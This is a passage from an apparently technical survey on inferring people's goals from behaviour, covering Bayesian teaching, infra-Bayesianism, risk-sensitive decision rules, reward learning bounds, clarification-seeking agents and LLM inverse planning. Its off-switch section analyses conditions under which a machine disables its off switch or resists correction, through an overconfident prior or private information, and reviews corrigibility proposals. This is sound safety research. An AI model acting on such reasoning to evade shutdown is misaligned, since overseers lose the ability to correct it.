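A larger α makes the teacher more likely to choose the most informative path. Suppose a walker has two mornings to show an observer that the goal is the bakery, and the observer starts with equal probabilities for north, the station and the bakery. A walker who only wants bread uses both gates half the time. With α = 2, a walker who is teaching uses both 86% of the time, because using the same gate twice would suggest a preference. After seeing the walker use both gates, an observer who thinks the walker is just buying bread gives the bakery a probability of 0.58, while an observer who knows the walker is teaching gives it 0.76.

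Ho and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Half tried to reach the goal, and half tried to show a partner where it was. Out of three attempts at each of two goals, those showing a partner took the more informative route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for those just trying to reach the goal. They did this even though entering the goal would have revealed it. They also tended to swerve on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

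In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Those demonstrating the task lingered on the safe colours and went back and forth between them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. The teaching model described the demonstrators' behaviour better than the ordinary model, even when the researchers let the ordinary model be noisier.

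An ordinary maximum likelihood algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, also learned the rewards better from people who were trying to teach. A wrong behavioural model can therefore do well if the demonstrator is trying to help. But the researchers had allowed only the goal tile to have a positive reward. Without that restriction, the algorithm might have inferred from the loops that people enjoyed the safe tiles. An observer who doesn't know whether someone is teaching could think the person values something they did only to teach.

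### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

All these remedies still assign each action a single probability under each goal. The observer can instead use a range of probabilities. Suppose the observer allows a station walker's chance of going north to be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, while keeping it at 0.9 for the park. The nine Norths and one South are then between 1 and 43 million times as probable if the walker is heading for the park as if they are heading for the station. The observer can't rule out the station, which is the right conclusion for someone who knows nothing about the state of the path.

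Infra-Bayesianism, developed mainly by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is a mathematical theory of learning built on sets of this kind. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) argues that ordinary Bayesian agents need replacing because an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and others like it, so the truth will almost always be outside its list of hypotheses. A Bayesian agent does well on average over the worlds on its list, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in the single, unlisted world where it has to act.

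Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are called laws. A law gives, for each situation and action, a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. It can describe one regularity, such as that hot stoves burn, and leave everything else open. The agent judges a policy by the worst environment that the law allows:

loss(policy, law) = max over allowed environments of expected loss(policy, environment)

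Its regret is this loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve. Researchers picture the worst case as an opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and does as much harm as the law allows. The method is still partly Bayesian because the agent can have a prior over laws, and it uses worst-case reasoning for whatever each law leaves open. Kosoy has proved that an agent can learn any class of laws with finitely many hidden states, with regret approaching zero as the agent becomes more patient. The proof assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

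In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi asks how much these guarantees achieve. An ordinary learner may do well in every environment on its list and still act foolishly whenever it sees some regular pattern that those environments make very unlikely. Laws can remove some of these weaknesses. For example, suppose each item in a sequence depends on whether its position is divisible by a square number above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. A law that fixes only every fourth and every ninth item leaves about 6% of the items unexplained. Murphy could easily produce the sequence under this law, so an agent that has learned the law has to avoid acting foolishly when it sees the sequence.

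Matolcsi finds the guarantees that researchers can currently prove "pretty weak". He gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects everything else to be as bad as possible, as if an adversary called Murphy chose what happens. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. If none of the agent's laws explains so much good luck, Murphy would never have allowed such a day, even to trick the agent. The guarantee then places no limits on what the agent does next, so the agent may touch the stove.

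One proposed solution is to add laws that limit the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi objects that such a law must average over some period, and longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually break any law with a fixed period. An average over the agent's whole life would depend on how patient the agent is, which the definition of learning doesn't allow. He still considers infra-Bayesianism an improvement on classical theory, which offers guarantees only if the full model of the environment is on the list.

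### Worst-case reasoning about a user's values

Kosoy hopes to use this theory in an AI that learns what its user values and acts on those values. Her hypothesised protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, uses a version of the theory in which hypotheses describe the physical world itself rather than what the AI observes. This matters because people care about things they may never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria. The protocol treats the user as an agent, so it also needs a theory of which systems are agents and what their goals are.

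Armstrong and Mindermann's result seems to rule out such a theory, since any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Kosoy disagrees, arguing that much irrational behaviour comes from limited information or computation, or from noise, and that people recognise it as irrational and often change it when someone points it out. This fits Alice, who might well agree that she should have started earlier, but it fits Bob less well if he denies that smoking harms him. Either way, Kosoy's argument is itself an assumption about how people choose.

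Worst-case guarantees also may not suit this task. In the theorems that Matolcsi discusses, the agent knows its loss function and is uncertain only about its environment, whereas an AI learning someone's values is uncertain about the loss function itself. If its laws allow every combination of goals and biases, a helper can do no better in the worst case than tossing a coin, as Armstrong and Mindermann found. To do better, someone has to write laws that exclude most of those combinations, and the model is then misspecified again for any user whose biases fall outside them.

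Murphy is also a poor model of a user who wants the AI to understand. The participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments made an effort to be informative. An AI that prepares for the least helpful behaviour its laws allow will learn less from such people than it could, unless those laws include the assumption that they are trying to teach.

Kosoy could reply that laws can express milder guarantees. She describes one in which the agent's regret grows only in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis, apart from a term that becomes negligible over time. This would help an agent that is roughly right about the world, but not the icy walker's observer, whose park model is at distance zero from everything that happens at the gates.

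## Acting and asking while the goal is uncertain

A helper who waits for certainty about someone's goal may never act. For example, observing someone at the gates, for however many mornings, can't show whether their goal is the park or the lake. The helper needs a rule for choosing between actions whose value depends on the goal, and one of those actions is often to find out more.

### Where to send a parcel

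Suppose the observer has a parcel for the walker. Sending it to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. The observer can also ask the walker first, which reveals the right place but subtracts 0.2 from the value, so asking is always worth 0.8.

The usual Bayesian rule is to choose the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior. After North, North, South, the informed observer gives the park a probability of 0.73. Sending the parcel there has an expected reward of 0.73, which is lower than that of asking, so the observer asks. After 100 mornings, 90 of them North, the park's probability is 0.96, and the observer sends the parcel there without asking.

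Other rules give more weight to the 4% chance that the walker is going to the lake. The value at risk (VaR), a measure from finance, is the highest reward that an action achieves with at least a chosen probability α:

VaR(X) = sup {x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}

Here X is the action's uncertain reward. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst outcomes, which have total probability 1 − α. Two other rules use only a set of possible goals, without probabilities. The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest reward is highest, and minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows all five rules applied after 100 mornings, with α = 0.95 and a confidence set that contains the park and the lake.

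| Rule | Score for sending to the park | Score for asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.96 | 0.8 | Send |
| Value at risk | 1 | 0.8 | Send |
| Conditional value at risk | 0.2 | 0.8 | Ask |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.8 | Ask |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1 | 0.2 | Ask |

The lake does not affect VaR, because sending to the park succeeds with probability 0.96 and the rule requires only 0.95. CVaR is the average reward over the worst 5% of outcomes. The lake makes up four fifths of these, so the average is 0.2.

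The observer who minimises regret loses 0.2 wherever the walker is going. The Bayesian who maximises expected reward loses nothing if the walker is going to the park and 1 if the walker is going to the lake. After only three mornings, both would have asked and lost 0.2 in either case. Over many northbound walkers, the Bayesian loses 0.04 on average if 4% of them go to the lake, and 0.5 if half do. Sending without asking is the better policy as long as fewer than a fifth go to the lake, but neither observer can tell from the record at the gates whether that is true.

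Asking can also be worthwhile for the Bayesian if the answer is useful more than once. Without asking, the average loss is 0.04 per parcel, whereas asking loses 0.2 once. An observer who has more than five parcels to send and never hears whether they arrived should therefore ask.

The worst-case rule and minimax regret agree in this example, but they can differ. Suppose the walker may have no use for the parcel, in which case sending it anywhere is worth 0 and asking is worth −0.2. Under the worst-case rule, the observer no longer asks and is indifferent between the destinations, because each has a lowest reward of 0. That choice is based on a possibility in which the observer can achieve nothing whatever it does. Under minimax regret, the observer still asks, because the regret from asking is never more than 0.2.

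### How much a learned policy might lose

Someone who has trained a robot from demonstrations may want to know how bad its policy could be before using it. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. If the possible loss is too high, the robot could request more demonstrations. They define the loss as the best possible total reward under the demonstrator's reward function minus the total reward of the robot's policy. Their method bounds it in three steps:

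1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk. The absolute values of the feature weights must add up to 1, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the loss.
2. Calculate how much the policy would lose under each sampled reward function.
3. Sort these losses and take one slightly above the 95th percentile, to allow for the limited number of samples.

In the grid experiments, the settings leave 495 samples. The 95th percentile is the 471st smallest loss, and the formula for 95% confidence gives the 478th.

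They tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 boards, with eight types of terrain whose rewards the program had to infer. Each move had a 30% chance of going sideways instead of in the chosen direction. The demonstrator was optimal, and each demonstration lasted 100 steps. In one test, the policy came from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, for which Syed and Schapire had proved a non-Bayesian guarantee. The table compares that guarantee with the Bayesian bounds.

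| Bound on the loss, with 95% confidence | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Boards where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Bayesian, 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Syed and Schapire's guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the Bayesian bound of 0.94 after one demonstration. For the stated settings, the formula in the paper's appendix gives a bound of about 102 instead of 142.59, which would reduce the number of demonstrations needed to about 11,800, still far more than one.

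The non-Bayesian bounds in the table are also too large to be informative. The rewards of any two squares differ by at most 1, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the user already knows that no policy can lose more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, well below the bound of 142.59. With the published figures, the bound falls below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations.

But the two bounds guarantee different things. Syed and Schapire's bound holds whatever the true feature weights are. If someone repeatedly collected new demonstrations and ran the algorithm, the loss would stay below the bound at least 95% of the time. The Bayesian bound applies to the demonstrations actually collected. Reward functions under which the policy loses more than the bound have a posterior probability of at most 5%, and the 95% confidence covers only the error from sampling. This guarantee depends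 on the prior and the behavioural model.

In their main experiment, Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and they correctly told the program that the demonstrator was almost perfect. The 98% accuracy shows that the calculation works under these conditions, but not how often the bound would hold for a demonstrator with unusual goals.

In a further experiment, the demonstrator departed from the behavioural model by taking an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. The parameter c, the β of the noisily rational model, sets how much weight the program gives the demonstrations. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were tighter than a worst-case bound. At c = 50, the program interpreted random moves as deliberate, and its bounds were often lower than the true loss. This matters in practice because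 earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because the results were sensitive to situations that occurred much more often than others. For the walker, this would reduce 100 mornings to one North and one South, so the step can do harm when the agent makes mistakes.

### Ranking three drivers

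The Bayesian bound has a clearer advantage when the demonstrations show why an action is bad. Brown and Niekum gave their program one 100-step demonstration from a driving simulator, in which the driver changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The program then had to rank three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. Brown and Niekum compared the Bayesian bound with a non-Bayesian worst-case bound, equal to the largest difference in any feature's total between the policy and the demonstration.

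| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, behind the one that aims at other cars. It allows for any reward function, including one that depends only on which lane the car is in, and the safe driver's lanes differ most from the demonstrator's. Collisions affect this bound less because they take up fewer steps. The Bayesian bound gives the correct order, since a demonstrator who didn't mind collisions would have been unlikely to avoid them for 100 steps. A less extreme non-Bayesian method could use the same evidence by first excluding reward functions that fit the demonstrator's choices poorly, so methods without a prior don't all have this problem.

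### Balancing the average and the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, went from evaluating a policy to choosing one. They argue that a purely worst-case rule is too cautious. It might make a car refuse ever to merge onto a busy motorway, or make a vacuuming robot avoid a patch of red flooring in case it is lava. But a rule that considers only the average could cause a disaster in medicine or driving. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted combination:

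λ × expected performance + (1 − λ) × CVaR of performance

Both terms use the posterior over reward functions. At λ = 1, the rule is the ordinary Bayesian one, and at λ = 0, only the bad tail matters. For the parcel after 100 mornings, sending it to the park scores 0.96λ + 0.2(1 − λ), while asking scores 0.8. The observer should therefore ask whenever λ is below about 0.79.

They use CVaR because it accounts for the size of the worst losses and is easier to optimise than VaR. Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. With CVaR, the problem is a linear programme when the environment has a finite number of states and its dynamics are known.

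Which policy counts as cautious depends on whether performance means total reward or total reward minus the demonstrator's. In one test, a single demonstration crossed white squares and avoided red ones, and the program had to find a route from a part of the board that the demonstration had not covered. When performance meant total reward, the cautious policy took a shortcut through one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a longer route would cross more of them. When performance was measured relative to the demonstrator, the cautious policy avoided red completely. Crossing red would compare especially badly under reward functions that punish it heavily, since the demonstrator would have done well under them.

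Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beat maximum entropy IRL and a worst-case method on both average and tail performance. They measured this under the posterior that BROIL optimises, so the comparison shows that BROIL achieves its own objective but doesn't test whether the posterior is right. They also state that the method does not guarantee safety. The QVIRL experiments showed that caution about the tail also requires an accurate estimate of it.

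*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movements and environments with unknown dynamics. The program runs its current policy, scores the results under every sampled reward function, and adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions that produced low scores.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to learn to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, given only three judgements about which of two demonstrations was better. White floor appeared so often in the preferred demonstrations that the inferred reward functions could easily assign it value in itself. A robot that maximised the mean reward function collected 1.6 pieces of rubbish per episode, and the best of the other five methods collected 3.4. The robust version collected 8.4 and almost never entered the border. It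 did better because it considered reward functions in which white floor was worthless or bad, so it could not rely on standing still to score.

Javed and colleagues obtained the figure of 8.4 with λ = 0.8, the best value they tried. Someone without access to the true goal would have to choose λ some other way. Training also became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 had worse average and tail performance than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

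### Choosing the next observation

A Bayesian can choose what to observe by calculating how much each option is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ P(goal) log₂ P(goal)

The expected information gain from an observation is the current entropy minus the average entropy after it. After three mornings, the informed observer's posterior has an entropy of 1.14 bits. Asking the walker would remove all of it, while watching the gates for another morning would remove 0.17 bits on average. After 100 mornings, asking would gain 0.24 bits and watching would gain nothing, because the walker would behave the same way whether the goal was the park or the lake.

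Information gain measures how informative an observation is, but not whether it is worth making. After three mornings, an answer would raise the expected value of sending the parcel from 0.73 to 1. This gain of 0.27 exceeds the 0.2 lost by asking, so asking is worthwhile. After 100 mornings, the gain would be only 0.04, which is too small to justify asking. Weak evidence can be worth waiting for if it might change the decision. If the observer waits for a fourth morning and sees North, the park's probability rises to 0.84 and the observer can send the parcel without asking. If the observer sees South, asking is still available. Waiting has an expected value of 0.828, compared with 0.8 for asking at once, so it is worthwhile if a morning's delay reduces the value by less than 0.028.

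An observer who wants a PAC guarantee instead collects enough observations to keep the error small whichever goal the agent has. In the walker example, 17 mornings kept the error below 5%. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm and CATY-IRL explore this way when inferring reward functions.

The informed Bayesian needs far less evidence to act, and prefers sending the parcel to the park over asking after a single North. That is a good choice if the prior is accurate, but half of all bakery walkers also start with a North. The PAC observer is protected against mistaking a bakery walker for a park walker, but needs 16 more mornings before acting.

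An observer can explore by posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, which means drawing one goal from the posterior and acting as if it were the true one. After three mornings, the observer would send the parcel to the park 73% of the time, the bakery 20%, the station 4% and the lake 3%. If the observer learns each day whether the parcel reached the walker, they can gradually identify the goal while sending few parcels to unlikely destinations.

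An observer using posterior sampling never asks the walker about the goal, however little effort asking takes. Someone who knew the goal would have no reason to ask, so asking is not the best action under any goal the observer might draw. The method is therefore better suited to tasks in which ordinary actions provide the evidence, such as recommending films, than to tasks in which the safest way to learn is to ask a separate question.

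### Learning from comparisons

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, analysed posterior sampling for a machine that learns from human preferences. In each round, the machine draws a possible set of Q-values from its posterior and finds the policy that would be best if they were correct. It runs this policy and the one from the previous round, and a person indicates which result is better. The model of the person's answer is

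P(first result preferred) = Φ(reward of first − reward of second)

where Φ is a known increasing function, usually the logistic curve. If the first result is better by 1, the logistic curve gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The machine updates its posterior with Bayes' rule and starts the next round. Comparing a new policy with an older one lets it try something new while keeping a familiar reference.

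They measured regret as the total reward lost by both policies compared with the best policy. After T rounds of H steps each, it is at most of the order of

H √(d T B)

where B grows only logarithmically with T. The number d, the Bellman eluder dimension, measures roughly how often a new situation can surprise a learner whose estimates fitted all the earlier ones. Since the total grows with √T, the average regret per round falls as 1/√T. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

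The theorem bounds regret averaged over the prior and assumes that the true Q-values were drawn from the same prior the machine uses, so it doesn't rule out high regret for a person whose preferences are very unlikely under that prior. Feng and Fu acknowledge that it is unclear whether posterior sampling can match the best worst-case guarantees in general. The non-Bayesian alternative keeps a confidence set of Q-values and acts on the most promising member. Its known regret bound for ordinary reinforcement learning has the same form.

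The bound also contains a large constant. B includes the square of a number κ, which must be large if the curve Φ becomes nearly flat, because comparisons between very unequal results then give little information about the size of the difference. Feng and Fu set κ to 2 for the logistic curve, but their definition requires it to be at least 1 divided by the curve's slope at a difference of H. This minimum grows about as fast as exp(H), so κ would be about 22,000 for a task with ten steps. The result is therefore better evidence about how regret grows than about how many comparisons are needed. Feng and Fu report no experiments, and they identify drawing from the posterior as the computationally hard step.

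### Language models that ask for clarification

Language models can ask their users questions, but they need a way to recognise when a request is incomplete. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report two scores before each action, one for their confidence in the action and one, from 0 to 1, for how incomplete the request seemed. If the second score reached 0.5, the model had to ask. Using two scores separates a hard task from an unclear one, which a single confidence score can't do.

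Matsnev tested the method on five models, including GPT-5.1, using online shopping and simulated household tasks. He removed important details from half of the requests, so that "a black leather bag" might become "a bag". He used F1 to score the models' decisions to ask, combining the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. The method averaged 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, outperforming two methods that used a single confidence score.

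These scores are less impressive than they seem, because half of the requests were incomplete and a model that asked every time would score 0.67. In the shopping task, scores ranged from 0.15 for GPT-5.1 to 0.76 for GLM-4.7. Across all the tests, the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the new one. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was consistently higher than its success rate.

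The reported number is not a posterior, and the threshold of 0.5 does not account for the cost of a question or a mistake. In the parcel example, a question has a cost of 0.2, so the observer should ask whenever the most likely destination has a probability below 0.8. Such a threshold works only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about a person's goal can also give a machine a reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of this, in which a machine aims to maximise a person's reward but is unsure what the person wants. The machine can take an action without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

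Let U be the action's value to the person, who knows it. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of U and 0. The machine knows only a probability distribution for U, and compares the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the machine's better choice without the person. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. If the machine is certain of the sign of U, it gains nothing from waiting.

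Suppose a delivery robot is about to take the parcel to the park, and a delivery to the wrong place is now worth −1 because the walker has to go and fetch it. Under the posterior after 100 mornings, delivering at once is worth 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. Waiting for a person who knows the right place is worth 0.96, because the person would stop a wrong delivery. The difference, 0.04, is the robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone.

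### When the incentive disappears

*The Off-Switch Game* relies on the assumptions that the person is fairly rational and that the machine is uncertain about what the person wants. As the delivery robot becomes more certain, the person must make fewer mistakes for waiting to be worthwhile. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 0.96 − ε, which is less than the 0.92 from acting without waiting if ε is above 0.04. After only three mornings, when the robot was less certain, it would have waited for anyone who erred less than 27% of the time.

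*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a general version of this conclusion. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, criticise the original paper for working out the machine's best action only under the unrealistic assumptions that its beliefs follow a normal distribution and the person's choices follow the softmax formula. The inequality for a rational person needs neither assumption, but exactly how much error a machine will tolerate depends on such details.

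A wrong prior or behavioural model can remove the incentive when it is most needed. The observer who didn't know about the icy path gave the station about one chance in 86 million of being the goal. A robot with that posterior would override any person, since anyone might err more often than that, and would take the parcel to the wrong place. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relays a similar objection by Carey to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share the goal of maximising the person's reward but only the person knows what that reward is. According to Carey, a machine with a wrong prior about the person's values or rationality can still resist correction within this framework.

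A robot that minimises its largest regret is less sensitive to the probabilities. As long as the park and the lake are both in its confidence set, delivering at once could cause a regret of 1, while waiting causes a regret of at most ε. It therefore waits for anyone who is right more than half the time, even if the lake is very unlikely. It would also wait in the icy case because the lake is still in its set, although the station is not. If the set contained only the park, this robot would have no reason to wait either.

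A machine can also resist shutdown because it has better information than the person. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can make even a machine with the right goal avoid shutdown. For example, a robot that has just seen the walker turn towards the lake might expect a person who hasn't seen this to stop a correct delivery. *The Veto Variable* attributes a related condition to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves. If the machine can learn what the person wants from another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. The incentive to defer therefore depends on the person being the best source of information, and a machine that is good at inferring goals from behaviour will often have another source.

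One reply, which the signalling-game paper raises as a question, is for designers to use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring. Such a prior would help against overconfidence, but it would no longer describe what the designers believe, and enough data would outweigh it on any question that can be answered from the data.

Other replies don't rely on uncertainty about the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of utilities, which *The Oversight Game* describes as ranked in order of priority. Part of the definition concerns whether the off switch works, meaning that the machine ends up off if it waits and the person orders it to stop. *Core Safety Values* claims to prove that these utilities are enough for the machine to accept correction in a version of the game where each side may have private information. A machine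 confident about the goal would then keep its switch working because that has priority over the task.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result assumes a machine already trying to maximise the person's reward, and building such a machine is an open problem. The paper offers a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing the modified goal accepts updates, whether or not the original goal matches the person's. This protects the person from some errors in the inferred goal, but designers still have to make sure training gives the machine the modified goal and not something close to it.

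## Inferring goals with neural networks and language models

All the methods so far require someone to decide in advance which goals an agent could have. This is easy for a walker choosing between two gates, but harder for a person in a kitchen who might be looking for any of a hundred things. A neural network can learn to predict behaviour without a list of goals. A language model can write the list, or estimate how someone with each goal would act.

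### Prediction without a list of goals

Suppose an engineer has the logs of a million walkers and trains a network to predict each walker's next gate. One part of the network compresses a walker's past mornings into a few numbers, called a representation. The rest uses those numbers to compute the probability that the next gate is North. Training adjusts the whole network to make the gates the walkers chose as probable as possible.

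With enough data and a large enough network, the forecast for a record approaches the share of walkers with that record who went north the next morning. If 60% of walkers are going north, 30% to the station and 10% to the bakery, this share is 0.79 after North, North, South, which matches the informed Bayesian observer's forecast. The population in the logs takes the place of an explicit prior, but like a prior, it can be wrong for the walkers being observed. In the population where half the walkers want bread, the right forecast is 0.60, but this network would still give 0.79.

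Rabinowitz and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2018. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes how it learned to predict several classes of agents with different preferences and policies, and could then extrapolate a new agent's likely policy from only a few actions. This is meta-learning, in which training on many agents teaches a network how to learn about a new one.

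A representation can support good forecasts without containing a goal. For the walker, the number of mornings and the number of Norths are enough to make the forecast. An observer can then train a smaller model, called a probe, to infer the goal from these numbers, using walkers whose goals the observer already knows. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the goal, though the network may not use that information in its forecasts. No probe can distinguish walkers going to the park from walkers going to the lake if both leave the same records.

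The network may also rely on clues that accompany a goal only some of the time. If the logs mention luggage, it might learn that people with suitcases go south, and then make the wrong prediction for someone using a suitcase to carry a picnic. Gelpí and colleagues note a similar concern that neural networks that reason about other minds may solve researchers' tasks through shortcuts.

An observer can check the network's uncertainty without knowing anyone's goal. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 79% probability happen 79% of the time. In the population with more bakery walkers, North would follow this record only 60% of the time, so the check would expose the error. But a network that ignored every record and always gave the population average of 62% would also be calibrated in the original population. So the observer should also check that the forecasts distinguish between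 walkers and remain accurate on unfamiliar mornings, such as after a thaw. Without the test on unfamiliar mornings, a network trained during an icy winter could forecast a station walker's gates perfectly while a probe labelled the walker's goal as the park.

### Language models that propose goals

Gelpí and colleagues use a language model to supply the parts of Bayesian inverse planning that researchers usually write by hand. Their method, LAIP, works as follows:

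1. The language model proposes possible goals or preferences and gives each a prior probability.
2. It describes the agent's situation, including what the agent can and can't see.
3. For each goal, it estimates how likely the agent would be to take each available action.
4. When the agent acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to these estimates.

In the first test of LAIP, an agent chooses among three restaurants for lunch and can see whether a restaurant is open only from certain rooms. It heads for the Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. This suggests that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Among 20 candidate rankings, LAIP using GPT-4o gave this one a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o on its own gave it 1.2%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, the probability LAIP gave this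 ranking fell to 0.3%.

A second test compared seven language models with an exact Bayesian calculation on ten routes. When ordinary code applied Bayes' rule, the results correlated significantly with the exact answers for all seven models, with a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the models received the same kinds of priors and likelihoods but had to calculate the posterior themselves, only three models' results correlated significantly with the exact answers, and none did when the models were asked for the answer directly. For smaller models, much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code. The exact calculation assumes an agent that nearly always takes the most efficient route, so agreement with it doesn't show that LAIP would work equally well on real people.

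Gelpí and colleagues also used the goal questions from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in a simulated apartment. The table gives the percentage of these questions answered correctly from written descriptions.

| Type of goal question | GPT-4 alone | LAIP with GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has a true belief | 48.0 | 78.4 | 85.8 |
| Person has a false belief | 42.7 | 46.6 | 76.7 |
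| Person has updated a belief | 2.7 | 80.4 | 65.0 |
| Question involves future actions | 42.7 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| All | 34.0 | 67.5 | 74.0 |

Each question compares two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 2.7% when someone had updated a belief, so it almost always favored the wrong answer. LAIP corrected this, but did no better than guessing when the person had a false belief. An earlier hybrid, which used a smaller language model trained for the task, scored 68.0% on those questions. LAIP's likelihoods are probably the problem, since Bayes' rule can't correct bad estimates of how people with false beliefs act.

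The last experiment had no fixed list of actions. Alice, a simulated office worker, likes Thai and Indian food, but illness or a lack of choice makes her eat something else at three of four meals. LAIP generated 20 hypotheses about her tastes and six possible actions for each meal, then compared her actual choice with those actions by similarity of meaning. It assigned a probability of 37.1% to her true preferences, compared with 4.7% for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food. This illustrates well why the situation matters, but it is only one invented scenario.

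LAIP assigns zero probability to any goal that the language model doesn't generate in the first step, whatever the agent does later. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may also generate stereotyped goals, and suggest revising the list of goals as evidence arrives. Their current version keeps the number of hypotheses fixed, and considering more requires more calls to the language model.

### Better likelihoods

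If the likelihoods are the weak point, one remedy is to train a language model to estimate them. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos, then used the change in its predictions to adjust a much larger model:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action)

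Suppose the large model gives a probability of 0.6 that someone looking for wine will open the cabinet and 0.4 that they will open the fridge. If training moved the small model from 0.5 for each to 0.8 and 0.2, the combined probabilities become about 0.86 and 0.14. The large model contributes general knowledge, and the small one adds what it learned about the task in training. Bayes' rule then uses the probabilities of the person's actions at each step to compare possible goals and beliefs.

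Zhang and colleagues also used MMToM-QA, which has 300 questions about beliefs as well as the 300 about goals. Their method used the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly from text alone.

| | Goal questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini alone | 46.8 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 51.4 | 61.5 |
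| Zhang and colleagues' method | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| People | 74.0 | 82.5 |

With video as well as text, the method scored 81.3% on all questions, while people scored 93.0%. The table doesn't isolate the effect of Bayes' rule, because the language models tested alone were different from the one used in the method. A closer comparison used Llama 3.1 without the small model, apparently within the same Bayesian procedure. It scored 69.4% overall with video and text, but only 21.3% on goal questions where the person had updated a belief. Adding the small model raised the score on those goal questions to about 76%, so most of the gain on them came from better likelihoods.

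The training videos came from the same kind of simulated apartment as the test, so Zhang and colleagues also tried five new settings, including ancient Egypt and outer space. The method still scored about 80%, which makes it unlikely that the small model had just memorised facts about apartments.

### Language models that write the planning problem

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write a small program describing the environment and the agent. Their system, LIRAS, also uses the language model to read the positions of objects from images. A Bayesian planning program then computes how a noisily rational agent would act and infers the agent's goals, beliefs or costs.

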